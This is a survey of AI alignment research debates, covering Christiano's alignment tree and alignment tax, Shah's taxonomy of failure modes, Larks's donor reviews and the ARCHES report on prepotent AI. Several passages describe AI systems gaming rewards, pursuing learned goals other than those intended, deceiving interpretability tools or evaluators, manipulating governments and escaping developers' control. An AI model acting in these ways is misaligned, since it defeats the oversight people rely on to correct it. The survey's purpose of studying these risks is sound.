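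Shlegeris liked Paul Christiano's definition of "gradual", in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. A four-year doubling is growth of about 19% a year, so even in a gradual change the world would already be changing very fast before human-level AI arrived.

Shlegeris was slightly more optimistic than Shah about the technical problem, but his estimate of the risk was ten times as high. For a rough calculation, suppose both put 30% on cheap alignment methods arriving in time, and that there is no catastrophe if they do. The overall risk is then 0.7 × q, where q is the chance of catastrophe without such methods. The gap must therefore come from q, which is about 71% given Shlegeris's overall risk of 50% and about 7% given Shah's 5%. Shah gave perhaps a 30% chance that the first thing developers try would just work, which explains some of the difference.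 Shlegeris thought they disagreed mainly about how well people would coordinate and how strongly incentives would favour alignment.

Shah expected early failures to alert everyone. For example, an AI cashier might give away meals because it had learned to maximise tips. Engineers would want to fix such problems, regulators would step in as they did with cars and aircraft, and companies might agree to hold back. Shlegeris replied that customers can't easily tell an aligned product from one that only seems aligned. Careful companies would lose sales, and countries without regulation would gain an advantage. Shah thought the world had handled biotechnology reasonably well, but Shlegeris thought a similar performance on AI would be nowhere near good enough. He was slightly persuaded by Shah's example of Waymo, which had been slow to deploy self-driving cars, apparently for safety reasons.

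They also disagreed about testing. Shah thought that trying methods on weaker systems first would add a lot of safety. Shlegeris doubted that this would cover the most important cases, because some problems might not occur in a system as capable as a dog but then appear in one as capable as a person. In 2016, *Concrete Problems* had also relied on the assumption that tests on weaker systems would be informative about stronger ones.

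Shah and Shlegeris also disagreed about impact penalties. Shah thought a penalty might stop a system from seizing resources while still letting it do ordinary things, such as running a company. Shlegeris expected that a capable system would either find a way around any definition of impact or become useless. By the end of the exchange, Shah wondered whether they had the same uncertainty and Shlegeris was just stating it more strongly.

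### Larks's reviews for donors

In yearly reviews from 2016 to 2021, Larks compared what each organisation had produced with its budget, rather as a securities analyst looks at companies. For each review, Larks read the year's papers and described the main ones.

Larks also estimated how urgently each group needed donations:

years of reserves = (cash and grants) / (next year's budget − funding already committed)

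A hypothetical charity with $3 million in hand, a $2 million budget and $0.5 million already promised would have two years of reserves. Larks thought one year was usually plenty.

The entry on MIRI for 2018 shows the difficulty with this approach. MIRI planned to spend about $4.8 million in 2019 and said it had about 1.5 years of expenses in reserve. It had published almost nothing in 2018 under its new privacy policy. Larks saw good reasons for secrecy and worried that donors who insisted on publications might push researchers to reveal something dangerous. But outsiders could not distinguish a group that was keeping its results private from one that had found nothing. One solution was for large donors to read the private work and vouch for it, though Larks knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. MIRI announced in 2020 that this research had failed, which suggests it was reasonable to worry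 that secrecy could hide a lack of results.

Larks believed that interesting problems attract researchers, solutions give the field prestige, and prestige attracts more researchers. Counting papers makes more sense on this view, because a good paper is itself a step towards impact. It works less well for a group that hopes to advise one laboratory privately, or for a new group with no record. In one review, Larks admitted to having failed "to reduce charity selection to a science" and to weighing output against resources subjectively. Larks later called the reviews "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and was never sure how many people they had helped.

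### Publications as evidence of impact

Running coverage helps readers follow an argument over time. In early 2018, for example, two posts made a strong case that AI progress would be gradual. Shah noted in his review that almost nobody had published a reply, although many researchers still disagreed. A reader who only counted posts would have thought the debate was nearly over.

Shah covered only public documents, so he left out plans and unfinished work. When Perry asked about MIRI's research on agency, Shah said he didn't know its current ideas because MIRI had mostly stopped writing. Even Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI, didn't see how its agency research led to a good alignment strategy.

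Shah's choice of items was also personal, and became more so. In 2021 he wrote that he was selecting articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and that other researchers would probably pick quite a different set. He told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work, because steady progress on a known problem might matter a great deal to the world without being something other researchers needed to hear about. He added that when a paper did not impress him, his opinion almost always rose after he talked to its authors, which is a good reason to be careful with any survey based only on reading, including Larks's.

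Even after three years, Shah was unsure how much good the newsletter did. In the first year he received a comment on its content only about once every three or four weeks. He worried a little that nearly everyone in the field might come to believe something because they had all read it in the newsletter, but he doubted this would happen with more than a few big, often repeated ideas.

Other people took over parts of the work. By October 2022 Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, was producing a regular update as a newsletter, podcast and video series, described in *Newsletter for Alignment Research*. For the field as a whole, the yearly shallow reviews have been the closest replacement in 2025 and 2026. Unlike Larks's reviews, the first shallow review, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), is not mainly meant to direct donations. It gives funding amounts and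 rough staff numbers, so readers can see that a group is working on something before it has published a paper.

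## Conference talks by Christiano and Shah

The newsletter and the yearly reviews covered hundreds of papers, but readers mostly had to work out how the pieces of research related to each other. Two conference talks offered a way to organize the research. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, gave *Current Work in AI Alignment* in 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. The EA Forum dates the transcript to 3 April 2020. Shah gave *What's Been Happening in AI Alignment?* in 2020.

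Christiano wanted to show how his own research fitted into the wider aim of making AI go well. He posted the main slide separately as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), adding that he often wished people were clearer about some of the distinctions it draws.

### Christiano's tree

The slide breaks one large goal into smaller ones. Shah went through it layer by layer in issue 95 of the *Alignment Newsletter*. In this version, bold marks the path that leads to Christiano's own work:

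- **Make AI go well**
  - Make AI competent
  - **Make AI aligned**
    - Pay the alignment tax
    - **Reduce the alignment tax**
      - Improve algorithms that people can already align
      - **Make existing algorithms alignable**
        - Planning
        - Deduction
        - **Learning**
          - **Outer alignment**
            - Learn from a teacher
            - **Go beyond the teacher**
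              - Extrapolate from what the teacher showed
              - Infer what people really value
              - **Build a better teacher**
          - Inner alignment
  - Cope with the impacts of AI

Christiano uses "aligned" to mean that a system is trying to do what its operator wants, a property he calls intent alignment. An aligned system can still fail through lack of competence, as when an AI assistant books the wrong flight because it misread a date. Booking a worse flight because the airline pays a commission would be an alignment problem. Christiano puts most robustness work under competence, along with understanding people well. DeepMind's pet-washing robot would therefore mostly be a competence problem, while the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would belong under alignment.

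In December 2021 Christiano explained to Daniel Filan, host of the AI research podcast AXRP, why he cared most about what systems are trying to do. He imagined a world in which machines do nearly all the important thinking, as if there were ten bad employees for every human. In that world, people might not be able to fire the machines, because the machines could also control how the work gets handed to someone else.

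Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He also thought that misaligned intentions made up only about half of the risk early in the transition to AI doing most of the thinking. The rest included AI that changes people's values through unusually persuasive arguments, or that helps to start a war. So by his estimate, complete success under "make AI aligned" would leave a lot of danger in the other two branches.

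Alignment can also be hard to distinguish from competence. Suppose a system watches someone's behaviour and infers the wrong goal. It might be trying to help but be mistaken about what the person wants, or it might be pursuing something else, and its designers can't tell which by looking at its neural network. Christiano accepted that "intent" was a shorthand that wouldn't apply cleanly to real systems. He said most of his research had the more modest aim of building systems that aren't trying to do the wrong thing.

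### The alignment tax

The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* page defines the tax as the additional cost of making AI aligned, compared with unaligned AI. Markovial and Dakara describe two extremes and expect the actual tax to fall between them. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all the system's performance, so people must choose between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI.

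A hypothetical example illustrates why Christiano splits the problem into paying the tax and reducing it. Suppose an unaligned system would earn a company $100 million a year, while an aligned one would earn $80 million because it often stops to check with people. The tax is $20 million. If the company will give up at most $5 million for safety, it will deploy the unaligned system.

Persuasion, or an agreement with competitors, might raise the amount it will give up from $5 million to $12 million. Technical research might cut the tax from $20 million to $10 million. Either change alone would leave the tax above the amount it will give up, but together they make the aligned system acceptable.

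Competition makes the alignment tax harder to accept. Christiano told Filan that he was terrified of an algorithm whose outputs were both unusually valuable and unusually likely to lead to disaster, for reasons that its users didn't understand. A careful company would refuse to use the outputs and lose business, while companies willing to accept some chance of disaster every year would end up steering the future. Christiano therefore wanted aligned AI to work as well as any other AI, and said this mattered much more to him than to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI.

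Researchers can reduce the tax either by improving an algorithm that people already know how to align or by finding a way to align the algorithms that developers already use. The table compares the two approaches using an invented performance score. It assumes that the alignment method for the leading algorithm always preserves 80% of that algorithm's performance.

| | Now | After several years |
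|---|---|---|
| Leading algorithm, unaligned | 100 | 150 |
| Separate algorithm that people can already align | 80 | 90 |
| Leading algorithm, made alignable | 80 | 120 |

Both aligned options lose 20 points at first. Later, the separate algorithm loses 60 points because it has fallen behind, while the aligned version of the leading algorithm loses 30, still a fifth of the total. This is why Christiano hoped to transform a whole class of algorithms, such as deep reinforcement learning, so that improvements would carry over automatically. His hope depends on the aligned version keeping 80% of the original's points as the algorithms become more capable, which nobody could check in 2019.

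### Teachers and better teachers

Christiano next asks which kind of algorithm needs aligning and chooses learning. He had written about the inner alignment of learning algorithms but had mostly worked on outer alignment.

Outer alignment is easier when a person understands the task. The system can copy the person's behaviour, learn from the person's ratings, or work out what the person is trying to achieve. Christiano thought learning from ratings could often do better than copying, and it only requires the person to tell which of two attempts is better.

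People can't always tell how well a task has been done. Christiano gave the example of an infrastructure bill, where most people would struggle to say which of two drafts would serve the country better. He also described an AI that writes emails. Its owner could rate each email before it goes out, but an AI that had sent a hundred billion emails might know far more than the owner about what gets a good response. The owner could instead wait for the reply, or even judge the friendship three years later. Waiting makes the results easier to see, but it also gives the AI more room to manipulate whatever the owner uses to judge them.

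Christiano's tree lists three ways for a system to go beyond its teacher. It could extrapolate from easier cases, though learning algorithms had a poor record in unfamiliar conditions. It could infer what people value, but then it would have to separate their values from their mistakes, and Christiano knew of no data that does this cleanly. The third way, which he preferred, was to build a better teacher, for instance through iterated amplification.

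### From the bottom of the tree to the top

The bold path, read upwards, shows how the research could have an impact. A better teacher can supervise work that no person could judge alone, which provides an objective for systems more capable than people. Together with inner alignment, this would let developers align the learning algorithms they already use. The alignment tax would fall, more developers would choose aligned systems, and AI would be more likely to go well. The classifications from DeepMind and others barely covered why developers would adopt safer designs, whereas Christiano included developers' willingness to accept the tax in his.

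The tree is less clear about which boxes are alternatives. Christiano told Filan that research problems form something like "an or of ands": there are several approaches, and each has several necessary parts. Outer and inner alignment are both necessary on the bold path, but only one way of going beyond the teacher has to work.

The difference matters for deciding what to work on, because a project needs both outer and inner alignment but only one way of going beyond the teacher. If outer and inner alignment each have an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of getting both is 25%. If three ways of going beyond the teacher each have an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A fourth way would raise that number, but it would not help a project that fails at inner alignment.

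By 2021 Christiano no longer expected the final solution to divide neatly into outer and inner parts. In *Low stakes alignment*, he called the aim of finding a good objective "pretty vague" and replaced it with the more precise case where no single decision can do much harm. In that case, developers with a good reward function could keep retraining the system on its mistakes. The remaining problem is a system that behaves well until one decision in a quadrillion, when it starts killing people. Christiano liked this split because it makes an assumption about the world outside the algorithm. By contrast, assuming that a system will adopt its training objective can hide most of the difficulty.

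Alex Turner of CHAI later criticised a common version of the plan, in which developers write down precisely what people want, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises Turner's view that every step contains either a serious, unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If Turner is right, the lower part of the tree makes alignment harder than necessary. The upper part could still hold, since developers would still have to weigh the drawbacks of whatever method worked.

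### Work without a box

Shah liked the tree and commented on it in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (2019). He noticed that only alignment had a tax, and thought that coping with AI's impacts would probably need extra work too, though perhaps not technical work. He was less worried about competence, because a system with the right motivation would hopefully check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible.

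He also noticed that policy work appears in two places, under paying the tax and under coping with impacts, and that better coordination could help with both. Concerns about publishing GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had encouraged work on detecting machine-written text and discussion of when not to release a model. Shah wasn't sure that the upper layers would make as much sense for a powerful AI based on deduction, since that would depend on how the system became powerful.

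Jack Koch, who redrew the tree at the end of 2020, was puzzled by deduction for a different reason. If a system correctly derives theorems from its axioms, any bad result seems to be the fault of whoever chose the axioms. Shah replied that this was still an alignment problem. A system that perfectly maximises reward can also do harm if someone chose the wrong reward function.

Koch changed the tree in three places:

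- A new branch covers deconfusion, the aim that MIRI had adopted in 2018.
- Alignment becomes part of "delegation", a term from *ARCHES* that also covers groups of people handing tasks to groups of AI systems.
- "Objective robustness" replaces inner alignment as the general name for getting a system to keep pursuing its training objective. Inner alignment becomes the special case where the system runs an internal search with a goal of its own.

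The deconfusion branch fills the most obvious gap in the original, which has no box for most of MIRI's agent foundations research, though its work on decision theory might fit under planning. The omission partly reflects how Christiano liked to work. He told Filan that he would rather keep going on a concrete problem until he knew exactly what he needed from a theory of optimization, because it is hard to research a topic without knowing what you want to find out.

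The case for the delegation box is less clear. Shah told Koch that aligning one system with one person was a well-defined technical problem that didn't depend on current politics, and that a solution would help in the larger cases. Christiano's tree already had a place for the remaining problems, under "coping with impacts." Koch's change makes them more prominent but doesn't settle how much technical work they need.

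Koch also questioned the box for competence. Making AI competent serves the goal at the top, since an incompetent system can't do much good. But it may also increase existential risk, since a weak system can't threaten human survival. Someone who put "prevent existential catastrophe" at the top instead would have to remove the competence box or limit it to a few special abilities, such as defusing conflicts.

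Some work still has no obvious place in either version. Researchers can use forecasting to learn which subproblems matter, but it doesn't solve any of them. Penalizing a system's impact or running it in a sealed environment limits the damage it can do if it has bad intentions, but doesn't improve those intentions.

### Shah's argument and the answers to it

In *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, Shah began with an argument for risk. He said that powerful AI will transform the world, and that systems smarter than people could become the dominant force in it, much as people took over the habitats of gorillas. To Shah, this meant people should have a sound technical reason to expect the systems to be beneficial, though it didn't prove that disaster would follow. He thought they didn't yet have such a reason. He believed nearly everyone in the field accepted this much, despite disagreeing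 about many of the details.

Shah then describes more specific ways that things could go wrong and the research that responds to each:

| What could go wrong | Research meant to prevent it |
|---|---|
| People handle AI's effects badly, for example by fighting more destructive wars | Ways to combine many people's preferences, and better methods for philosophy |
| Powerful optimization leads to extreme results that everyday reasoning misses | Theories of how intelligence works, including MIRI's work on agents that are part of their environment |
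| Designers can't fully specify what they want | Value learning |
| A system that learns from people can't outperform them | Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling |
| Supervisors can't tell how a system produced its answer | Universality, which would give the supervisor everything the system knows |
| The trained system has a different goal from the one it was trained on | Adversarial training, verification and research on distributional shift |
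| A system tries to do something catastrophic | Impact penalties, systems that only answer questions, and sealed environments |

Shah uses height to illustrate the point about optimization. The average American man is about five feet ten inches tall, but most professional basketball players are well over six feet because teams select for height. An AI that selects very strongly for some result may likewise choose actions far outside the normal range. Researchers who take this seriously want arguments that cover every possible case, since an argument about the average case might not hold in the extreme cases such an AI could choose.

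Value learning includes assistance games, in which a person knows the true goal but can't state it, and the AI has to infer it while helping. This gives the AI a reason to ask questions and to accept being switched off. Solving these games takes an enormous amount of computation and requires a good model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. A theorem rules out inferring preferences in the fully general case, and Shah described the real-world case as "merely very, very difficult".

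The limit on outperforming people makes AI systems less useful. Shah's example is move 37 in a game that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move seemed crazy to people but turned out to be crucial. AlphaGo could find it because the rules of Go give a perfect test of who has won, so the system didn't need people to approve each move. The limit is also dangerous, by Christiano's argument about the alignment tax, because developers have a reason to use unaligned systems if aligned ones can't make such moves. Shah proposes getting around the limit by training a system to approximate, in a few minutes, what a person would decide after a thousand years of thought.

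Shah illustrates how a trained system could end up with a different goal by describing a search for computer programs that play noughts and crosses. Early on, the search might find a program that always starts in the centre. Eventually it might find one that itself searches through every possible move. That program wins at noughts and crosses, but in Connect Four it could keep trying to get three in a row and lose badly. Similarly, a neural network could learn to search for something that matched its training objective only during training. Adversarial training, which Shah's review had also described, searches for failures and is meant to catch such cases.

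Specification and adversarial training address separate causes of a bad goal, so success on one doesn't remove the need for the other. Impact penalties might prevent a disaster whatever caused the bad goal, which makes them a possible backup if the other research fails. Christiano's tree has no place for such a backup because it only lists what has to go right.

Shah called safe exploration, adversarial examples and research on uncertainty "pretty relevant" but couldn't see where they fitted in his scheme. He treated forecasting as a guide to choosing among agendas, since many make sense only in some possible futures. Researchers disagreed about whether AI progress would include sudden jumps, whether one agent or many specialised services would do the work, and whether bigger computers alone would be enough.

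### The same research in both schemes

Christiano divides a goal into smaller goals, while Shah groups research by the worry that it answers. This puts several lines of work in different places:

| Research | Christiano's tree | Shah's talk |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Build a better teacher | Outperforming the people who supervise |
| Safe exploration | Mostly competence | No clear place |
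| Impact penalties | No box | Preventing catastrophes |
| Agreements between developers | Pay the alignment tax | No clear place |
| Interpretability | A method for inner alignment | Helps with most of the other work |

A developer who wants to know what a result would make possible can follow Christiano's branches upwards. Shah's arrangement is better for a sceptic. It shows that doubting whether trained systems will develop goals of their own mainly weakens the case for one group of research and doesn't affect the case for value learning.

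Putting interpretability in a single category can leave out many of its uses. Christiano listed transparency among the methods for inner alignment. Shah did not assign interpretability to a group because it was "useful for everything". It could help an adversary find situations where a system misbehaves, people give better feedback, and a supervisor see why a system chose its answer.

By 2021 Christiano also described interpretability as a building block of many approaches, including some for outer alignment. He imagined an AI that plans to build a pleasant village in front of a camera while the rest of the world goes badly. People who judged the plan by the predicted video would approve it. But the AI would have to know what lay outside the picture to keep the camera pointing at the village, so a good enough interpretability tool might find that knowledge inside the network. Christiano saw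 few other credible approaches to this problem.

Shah's 2019 newsletter included Matthew Barnett's objection to relying on such tools. Barnett argued that a deceptive model could adapt to fool them, so people would need a checker about as smart as the model. Evan Hubinger replied that the tools might only need to stop deception from developing, and Shah agreed that this could be much easier if deception appeared gradually during training. If it appeared suddenly, the tools would have to work on a model that could already hide its deception.

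## ARCHES and Critch's ranking of research areas

Christiano's tree has a branch for coping with the impacts of AI but lists no research under it. In May 2020, Andrew Critch of CHAI and David Krueger of the University of Montreal released *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which covers much of the research that could go there. It describes 29 research directions and explains how each could make human extinction more or less likely.

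Critch and Krueger focus on extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad. If it happens this century, they expect people to be the cause. Humanity has survived the last 100 centuries, so Laplace's law of succession, a simple statistical rule, puts the chance of natural extinction in the next century at most at about 1/(100 + 2), or 1%. They don't argue that AI is likely to cause extinction. They also explicitly decline to rank the 29 directions.

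### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- The change is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including farming and industry.
- People can't stop or reverse it, even if every living person agrees to try. Steering the change in a different direction doesn't count as stopping it.

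A system can also become prepotent after its release. It doesn't have to be superintelligent, which would mean being much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, and it doesn't need general intelligence either. Critch and Krueger think any one of these abilities might be enough:

- Technological autonomy: doing science and engineering better than the world's top experts combined.
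- Replication speed: making copies and using up resources faster than people can respond.
- Social acumen: manipulating countries into giving up control of their resources.

Technological autonomy sounds close to superintelligence in practice, but the other two could be fairly narrow skills. A virus can kill a large animal by replicating quickly, without being more intelligent than the animal. CHAI's "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)" (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, adds that prepotence is more likely to come before superintelligence than after it.

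*ARCHES* calls a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its effects. Critch and Krueger expect most prepotent systems to be misaligned unless people work to prevent it. Machines can run underwater or on Mars, but people need clean water, complex food, and narrow ranges of temperature, oxygen and air pressure. Most large changes to the planet would leave at least one of these needs unmet.

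This argument is strongest for a system that nobody tried to make safe, but most of the disagreement is about systems that people have tried to make safe. Critch and Krueger accept that the risk depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but they don't estimate how much would be enough.

### Nine types of risk

Five of the risk types are ways someone might come to deploy misaligned prepotent AI. They come from a series of questions about the developers, and together they cover every case. The other four are social conditions that make such a deployment more likely, and Critch and Krueger don't claim that these four are the only ones.

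| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1a. Uncoordinated development | No single team is responsible. For example, one group's system gains a missing ability from another group's open-source code. |
| 1b. Unrecognised prepotence | The developers don't realise how powerful the system is or will become. |
| 1c. Unrecognised misalignment | The developers know that the system is prepotent but wrongly believe that people will survive it. |
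| 1d. Involuntary deployment | The system gets out against the developers' wishes, for instance because hackers steal the code. |
| 1e. Voluntary deployment | The developers release it knowingly, out of malice, indifference or confusion. |
| 2a. Unsafe races | Competing teams spend less on safety so that they can finish first. |
| 2b. Economic displacement | Automated companies trade mostly with each other and no longer need people. |
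| 2c. Enfeeblement | People lose skills through relying on AI, and then mismanage dangerous technology. |
| 2d. Impaired discussion | False alarms, party politics or secrecy stop people from discussing the risks properly. |

Economic displacement best shows why Critch and Krueger don't start from a single rogue machine. Suppose automated companies take over finance and manufacturing, then mining, oil drilling and forestry. If they can keep an economy growing without human workers or customers, people lose their bargaining power. The companies' waste and use of resources could then make the planet uninhabitable, even if each company did what its founders asked. Nobody would have decided to deploy the machine economy as a whole, so this scenario can also lead to type 1a.

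### One or many people, one or many systems

Critch and Krueger sort research by whether one or several human parties delegate to one or several AI systems. A company or government can count as one party if it is unified enough.

ARCHES also sorts research by three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do, and instruction is conveying to the system what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when the other two fail, for example by unplugging the machine.

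The 29 directions fall into these groups:

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party, one system | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One party, several systems | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Several parties, one system | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Several parties, several systems | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The last row has only four directions, which is a little surprising because ARCHES is known for its focus on many parties. The row is short partly because Critch and Krueger put each direction under the earliest heading that fits, so work on understanding one system is listed there even though it also helps with understanding many. The later rows also had less research to draw on. For controlling several systems on behalf of one party, Critch and Krueger could describe problems but no research that anyone could start on. One problem is that a safe way to shut down one system may be unsafe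 when used on all of them at once, just as a hospital can cope with one doctor being off sick but not with all of them.

### Two directions in full

Most of the directions come with a human analogy, a scenario in which the work prevents a disaster, and existing research to build on. Critch and Krueger also say which other directions the work would help and how it could backfire. They write that leaving out every direction that could backfire would have resulted in "a very empty document".

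The first direction, transparency and explainability, is another name for interpretability, and concerns one person and one system. ARCHES compares it to the records businesses must keep for the tax authorities, which make it harder to spend money illegally. Developers who could read a system's equivalent of these records might find a dangerous pattern before it led to a harmful action. They could then check a powerful system before deploying it, which would reduce risks of types 1b and 1c. They could also inspect any AI that protects their own computers, which would reduce risks of type 1d.

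Researchers had already built tools that display what happens inside a neural network, and methods that find the few inputs that most influence a particular decision. Critch and Krueger are warier of systems that explain themselves in ordinary language than of these. One technique for image classifiers produced explanations that didn't always match how the classifier had reached its answer. Training a system to give convincing explanations in effect trains it to deceive people whenever it is wrong, which would increase the risks the research was meant to reduce.

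Progress on transparency would help people follow what AI systems report to each other. It could also show whether a system had worked out what its oversight committee was saying in private. The main danger is that better tools would let engineers build more complicated systems than they otherwise could. If the tools then failed on systems close to prepotence, people would have very powerful machines they couldn't inspect.

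Direction 26, "capacity oversight criteria", concerns several parties and several systems. Researchers would work out what resources a group needs to build prepotent AI, so that governments could require groups above some threshold to register and accept audits. American farms already face extra rules when they pass certain levels of production, land area or fuel storage. Critch and Krueger want society to agree on which computing activities are obviously safe, which need the developer's own precautions, which need an outside regulator, and which nobody should carry out.

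Building prepotent systems to find these thresholds would be unsafe. Critch and Krueger suggest starting with games and measuring how much processing speed, memory or parallel computing a program needs to outperform people or other programs. Researchers could also study when a fast learner gains a lasting advantage over a slow one. Another research direction, which studies what a reasoner can do with limited computing power, would help turn these measurements into general limits. A mature theory might support a treaty in which two groups promise not to build AI that would make either group "relatively prepotent" over the other.

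This work could backfire too. Experiments in which one system dominates another might produce systems with a general tendency to dominate. Malicious groups would learn from published thresholds what to acquire, and ordinary companies might stay just below those thresholds.

Thresholds would also work poorly for type 1a. If audits start at 100 units of computing power, two companies with 90 each would both avoid them, even if their systems could become prepotent in combination. Regulators would have to consider what different groups' technology could do together, as Critch and Krueger recommend for type 1a.

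### Why one aligned system may not be enough

Critch and Krueger expect any good method for aligning one powerful system with one user to spread quickly. The developers would want to sell copies of the system, and competitors would want to reproduce it. Outsiders would demand a share of control over it, and the developers might disagree about how to use it. The world would soon have many such systems serving many different people.

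*ARCHES* separates the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Research on a single user with a single AI system helps later research on larger groups of users and systems. But it may also do harm by leading companies to release products before anyone understands how those products will interact. On 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to cause a sudden stock market crash. AI that can take a wider range of actions could have much larger effects of this kind.

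Better alignment could also make developers racing each other more willing to deploy their systems. Methods that work on weaker systems might give people false confidence about stronger ones. People can turn off a simple machine, but turning off one that runs a country's food distribution may be politically impossible.

Critch and Krueger also present a more hopeful view, in which people coordinate well enough without special technical preparation. For example, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Without predicting which view will turn out to be right, Critch and Krueger make a value judgement that it would be wise to study the many-party problems before the world urgently needs the answers.

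There is still a good case for working on alignment first, and *ARCHES* itself makes part of it. Critch and Krueger call alignment "the first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society. If nobody can get one system to serve one person, arrangements with many systems and many people are very unlikely to work. So someone who thinks alignment is hard and far from solved could accept the whole argument about many parties and still work on alignment. The choice depends on how hard alignment is, how much time there will be between solving it and needing the multi-party research, and how well existing institutions would cope.

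### Critch's scores

In November 2020, Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, supplied the kind of ranking that the joint report had avoided. Krueger was not an author. Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective" and gives three kinds:

- Helpfulness is how much a contribution to the area would help to prevent risks as bad as extinction, given how people are likely to use it. It doesn't assume that they will use it for safety.
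- Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about these risks would learn from the area.
- Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks necessary. An area can be popular and still neglected.

All scores are out of 10, and the 2030 figures are forecasts. The second column gives the simplest situation each area applies to, with the number of people first.

| Research area | People/systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
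|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | One/one | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Many/many | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | Many/one | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | One/one | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Many/one | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | One/one | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | None/one | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
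| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | None/many | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | None/one | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | One/one | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch's scores mostly follow from his view that technical research helps mainly by preparing for "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for AI to have certain effects or avoid others. Politicians find it hard to require something that looks technically impossible. Companies can call a demand unreasonable if a method for meeting it is ten years away, but that excuse is much weaker if researchers have already published one. Critch wants computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start working on ways to meet them now.

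Interpretability scores 8 because it would help developers judge their own systems and help outsiders hold them to account. Critch thinks its most important use may be to let institutions that rely heavily on AI understand each other well enough to cooperate. Accountability also scores 8 because, as Shah summarises in a comment on the post, people who learn to hold machine-learning systems accountable will probably start to hold the companies accountable too.

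Computational social choice is the study of algorithms that turn individual preferences into group decisions. Critch gives it a 7 because of a scenario he calls the "alignment revolution", in which companies learn to align powerful AI with individual customers and sell it widely, and society then changes too fast for people to follow. People would need algorithms to keep the combined behaviour of all the other algorithms in line with human wellbeing. Critch thinks leaving the design of these algorithms to future AI would be a terrible idea, because people would be less able to check whether its answers were reasonable.

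Companies already have strong reasons to pay for research in the two areas with a score of 1. Robustness lets them launch products, and preference learning helps them model customers and sell advertising. Critch applies the same reasoning to alignment in general, arguing that progress would mostly bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time for international treaties. Critch was somewhat nervous about posting this on a forum named after alignment. But in 2011 Critch had come to expect that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research, and now similarly worried that alignment would take off and create a need for what Critch calls "AI civility".

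An area with a low score for helpfulness can still be useful. Agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI worked on, scores only 3 because people could use it for harm as well as good, but it has the highest scores for educational value and neglect. To explain why the basics matter, Critch supposes that people carry out some AI operation a million times and want to be 55% sure that it never causes a disaster. Each operation then has to be safe with probability 0.55^(1/1,000,000), or about 99.99994%.

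### Objections to the scores

Much of the discussion under the post was about whether alignment research just speeds up deployment. Christiano suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 150 (invented numbers). At first it might release a product that scores 80 for reliability and 70 for speed. If research then makes reliability easier to achieve, it might release a safer product that scores 90 and 60. If the company instead releases anything that reaches 80 for reliability, the research only makes the release happen sooner.

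Critch replied in 2021 that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor seemed roughly correct. Neither of them offered data. Critch's reply also fits poorly with the rest of the post, because governments could require more reliability once better methods exist. That would be a case of research making a governance demand look reasonable.

Shah similarly objected that many governance demands will require companies to give their systems some loosely defined property, such as fairness. Developers will then need a way to train for that property, which is very close to preference learning, and a way to ensure it holds in new situations, which is robustness. Critch's two lowest-scoring areas may therefore be necessary for meeting the demands. I think this is the most damaging objection, because it applies even if Critch is right about the route to impact,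 and Critch didn't answer it.

Christiano also thought Critch had missed the most direct argument for alignment, which is that AI systems might competently do things nobody wants, and developers can prevent this if they can control what their systems are trying to do. Another commenter, Nisan, added that without better alignment methods, companies might release badly aligned products, and that some social choice methods would need well-aligned systems as components.

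The largest disagreement was over what happens after alignment succeeds. Christiano expected companies and governments to use aligned AI much as individuals would, and expected AI systems to represent people in markets and democracies. He thought institutions would still need improving, but that computer scientists might not be the best people to do it. Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power doesn't automatically make society healthier. He argued that AI systems also have to fit into society and be structured so that other people can see they are beneficial and fair. Otherwise, people will fight over what the systems are doing and whom they serve. Critch thought this was necessary to bring existential risk below about 3% or 1%.

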